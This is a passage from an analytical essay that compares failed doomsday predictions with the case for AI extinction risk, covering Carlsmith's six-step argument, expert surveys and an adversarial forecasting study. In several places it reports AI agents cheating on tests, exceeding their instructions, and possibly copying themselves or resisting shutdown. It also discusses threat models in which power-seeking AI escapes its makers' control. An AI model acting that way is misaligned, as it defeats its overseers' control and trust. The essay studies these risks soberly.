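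If the 48 expired forecasts were independent, their failure would mean the true success rate was probably below about 6 percent, but Ehrlich and the then Prince Charles each made several, and nearly all the forecasts concerned the same danger. The expired forecasts also had unusually short deadlines. Only 11 of all 79 forecasts dated from before 2000, so at least 37 of the 48 expired ones had deadlines of about 20 years or less. Some deadlines were for preventing a disaster rather than for the disaster itself. Prince Charles warned of "irretrievable ecosystem collapse" if people did nothing in time, and such a claim could be right even though nothing has collapsed yet.

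The sample may also make experts look worse than they are. Rode compiled the data from internet searches and online sources (*List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions*, 2019). Forecasts that admitted no uncertainty were easier to find online, and scientists made fewer of them. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81 percent of their forecasts, while other people did so in less than half of theirs.

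The third class seems closest to AI, but nobody has counted the alarms in it, and the cases that come to mind include both correct and false ones. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Before testing a bomb, his colleagues calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it, so this alarm about extinction was false. In 1945 a group of Manhattan Project scientists correctly warned that using the bomb would start an arms race. The biologists of 1974 were mistaken about the danger of routine cloning, and the assemblers Eric Drexler described have not been built. Without a full count, the rate of correct alarms in this class can be high or low depending on which cases are included.

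Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reject history as too unreliable a basis for predicting AI. If they are right, we can't learn anything about AI from the ignored warnings about asbestos and lead either. In their survey, they sort sceptical arguments by the kind of mistake behind each one, so they assume from the start that the sceptics are wrong.

### Why "no apocalypse so far" is weak evidence

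Because of the observer selection effect, a record of world-ending predictions can contain only failures. Even without that effect, the record is weak evidence against moderate risks. Landau-Taylor's list has roughly six separate alarms before AI. If each had a 50 percent chance of coming true, the chance that all six would fail was under 2 percent, so the record is strong evidence against forecasters who were that confident. If each had a 10 percent chance, all six would fail 53 percent of the time. The outcomes of two of the six, nuclear winter and global warming, also aren't known yet.

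It also matters whether a danger grows. Alexander imagines a patient who takes increasing doses of an untested drug while his doctor warns before each one that it might kill him. The patient is fine at 100, 250 and 500 milligrams, decides the doctor is a fraud, and dies at 1,000. The doctor had never said that a particular dose would kill him, so the earlier warnings weren't false predictions. People who say AI could become deadly at some level of ability are in a similar position.

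Such warnings should still lose credibility eventually. A reader of Astral Codex Ten worked through an example in which someone is 99 percent sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days, with each day equally likely. After one day without the event, the probability that it will ever happen has barely changed, but after 990 days it has fallen to about 50 percent. This reasoning works only if the forecaster has named a period. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did more than anyone to spread the idea that superhuman AI would kill everyone, deliberately gives no dates. That may be honest, but it means that no number of years without a catastrophe can count as evidence against his forecast.

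### The early signs applied to AI

In Mazur's sample, warnings from ordinary research were most often right. The 2016 forecast of reward hacking came from such research, but the claim about extinction came largely from Yudkowsky and other writers outside universities. Eminent researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio took it up later. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, was 5 percent. Depending on how the question was worded, 38 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more.

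A worried reader can say that no other industry's researchers have given such answers about their own work, but a sceptic can reply that these are opinions, whereas Mazur's scientists had findings. Landau-Taylor doubts that even a large number of such guesses is informative, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes the danger seriously, acknowledges that there is no standard method for producing them. The experts also disagree with each other. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses the fear. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes one camp that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't. In 2026 some people in the industry were still worried, including Dario Amodei and at least three of Anthropic's researchers.

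**Mechanism.** The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out the argument most carefully in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He broke it into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically, and can afford to | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
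| It is much harder to make such systems safe than to make unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps to estimate the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. The product was about 5 percent, and he later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The result depends heavily on the inputs, just as nuclear winter forecasts depend on estimates of soot. Six steps at 90 percent each give 53 percent, while six at 30 percent each give less than 0.1 percent.

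Sceptics say that arguments with many plausible steps usually fail at one of them. Carlsmith replies that the probability he gets by multiplying the steps together is a lower limit, because AI could cause a catastrophe without some of them. The lesson from ozone was to trust a mechanism as far as people have tested its steps. By that standard, the first four of Carlsmith's steps look more credible than they did in 2022, but the fifth is still a guess.

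**Replication.** Several companies and outside testers have found AI agents cheating and exceeding their instructions, so the precursors have been replicated very well. The estimates of extinction risk haven't been replicated in the same sense. Many of the people who give high numbers have read the same books and talk to one another, so their agreement resembles that of mobile phone studies that all relied on patients' memories. The same is true of sceptics who all assume that the world changes slowly.

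**Testability.** Scientists could check Molina and Rowland's theory before much ozone had been lost. With AI, they can test whether a system cheats, copies itself or resists being switched off, but nobody can safely test whether it would defeat humanity. People who are worried see this as the reason to act early, while to sceptics the risk looks like a claim that nobody can refute. Tests for precursors such as cheating could help resolve the disagreement if both sides said beforehand which results would change their minds, but few have done so.

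**Interests.** AI companies have reasons both to play down the danger and to play it up. Admitting that a product might kill everyone invites regulation, and Hinton left Google in 2023 partly so that he could speak freely. But calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises its power to investors, and strict rules may hurt small rivals more. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that the heads of leading AI companies have mentioned risks of about 10 to 25 percent and gone on building. Either they don't quite believe their numbers, or each thinks that somebody else would build the technology anyway. Both explanations are plausible, so neither their statements nor their actions are strong evidence of the risk.

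Anyone who sells chips or owns shares in AI companies also has a financial incentive to be reassuring about AI risk. Even forecasting websites are biased toward predicting survival, because forecasters who wrongly predict it would not be alive to lose points.

Isolated warnings were true more often than those that appeared among many others. This pattern favours the original argument for AI risk, because Turing, Wiener and the researchers of 2016 gave their warnings when few people were worried. Fear of AI became popular later, after a pandemic and decades of disaster films. That doesn't count against the earlier warnings, but it does count against claims made now, such as the suspicion that superintelligence had caused an airline's computer failure.

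On balance, these signs support the claim that AI systems can escape their makers' control and do serious harm. They don't settle whether this could end in extinction, because nearly all the supporting signs concern its precursors.

### One update from two starting points

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the sceptics worked on the question for a median of 80 hours and the concerned group for 31. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1 percent, and the median concerned participant at 25 percent. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12 percent and 20 percent.

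The two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics thought of a world that usually changes slowly, and one of them mentioned the Year 2000 bug, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap between them. Both also expected AI to keep advancing, and thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100.

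Suppose that both groups now accept the record of failed doomsdays as evidence, and agree that it is twice as probable if AI won't cause a catastrophe as if it will. This is a generous reading of the record, and the likelihood ratio is 1/2:

- Concerned: odds of 20:80 become 10:80, or 11 percent.
- Sceptical: odds of 0.12:99.88 become 0.06:99.88, or 0.06 percent.

The concerned participant's estimate has moved nine percentage points but is still about 185 times the sceptic's. Raising the sceptic's estimate to 20 percent would take evidence about 208 times as likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The history of other technologies offers no evidence close to that strong in either direction.

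The participants also looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The expected change is small partly because a person's current estimate has to equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Somebody who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance therefore can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later raising that to 1 percent.

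For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the organisers chose people who disagreed, so the gap between the sceptics and the concerned doesn't represent experts in general. All the forecasts predate the incidents of 2026. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would move them more than theory, and the Hugging Face incident was such a demonstration, though the agents were trying to beat a test. The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of some very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned put it at 40 percent.

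### What to do when people still disagree

People who disagree this much about a danger can still support some of the same measures. The median sceptic gave a 1 percent chance that AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 32 percent. With eight billion people alive, even the sceptic's figure implies an expected loss of at least 48 million lives. One sceptic wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance is 1 or 25 percent. If we weigh a measure's drawbacks against the expected loss, this is true of effective measures with small drawbacks, such as outside testing and better isolation of agents. It is not true of measures with very large drawbacks, since giving up advanced AI for decades might be worth it at 32 percent but not at 1 percent.

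The record supports Bailey's preference for trial and error when mistakes show up quickly and stay small. Trial and error works badly when the damage appears late, as with asbestos and CFCs. It has partly worked with AI, since companies learned from the break-in of 2026. But people can learn only from errors they survive. OpenAI's Sam Altman, whom Bailey quotes with approval, gave this as a reason to release weaker systems first.

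Alexander also argues, in another post on Astral Codex Ten, that new technology has been an excellent bet, but that nobody should stake everything on even an excellent bet. Suppose a gamble doubles your money nine times out of ten and otherwise loses all of it. It pays well on average, but someone who stakes everything each time has only a 35 percent chance of having any money left after ten rounds. A good record with technologies whose failures we could recover from is therefore a poor argument for one whose failure might leave no chance of recovery. Alexander concedes that every technology carries some tiny risk of this kind, and that a world that never tried to build AI would be depressing.

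*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, published on Astral Codex Ten, criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for moving from "nobody knows how AI will go" to "it will be fine". Concluding from the same ignorance that AI will lead to doom is no better. Yudkowsky has written that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such an attack could start a war, and that risk should count against the policy.

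The six-month pause that Bailey opposed, which no leading laboratory adopted, was milder and would have been easy to end, like the biologists' moratorium of 1974. But the letter also said developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident the effects would be positive, which could have stretched the pause into decades. Supporters of a pause would have a stronger case if they said beforehand which test results would end it.
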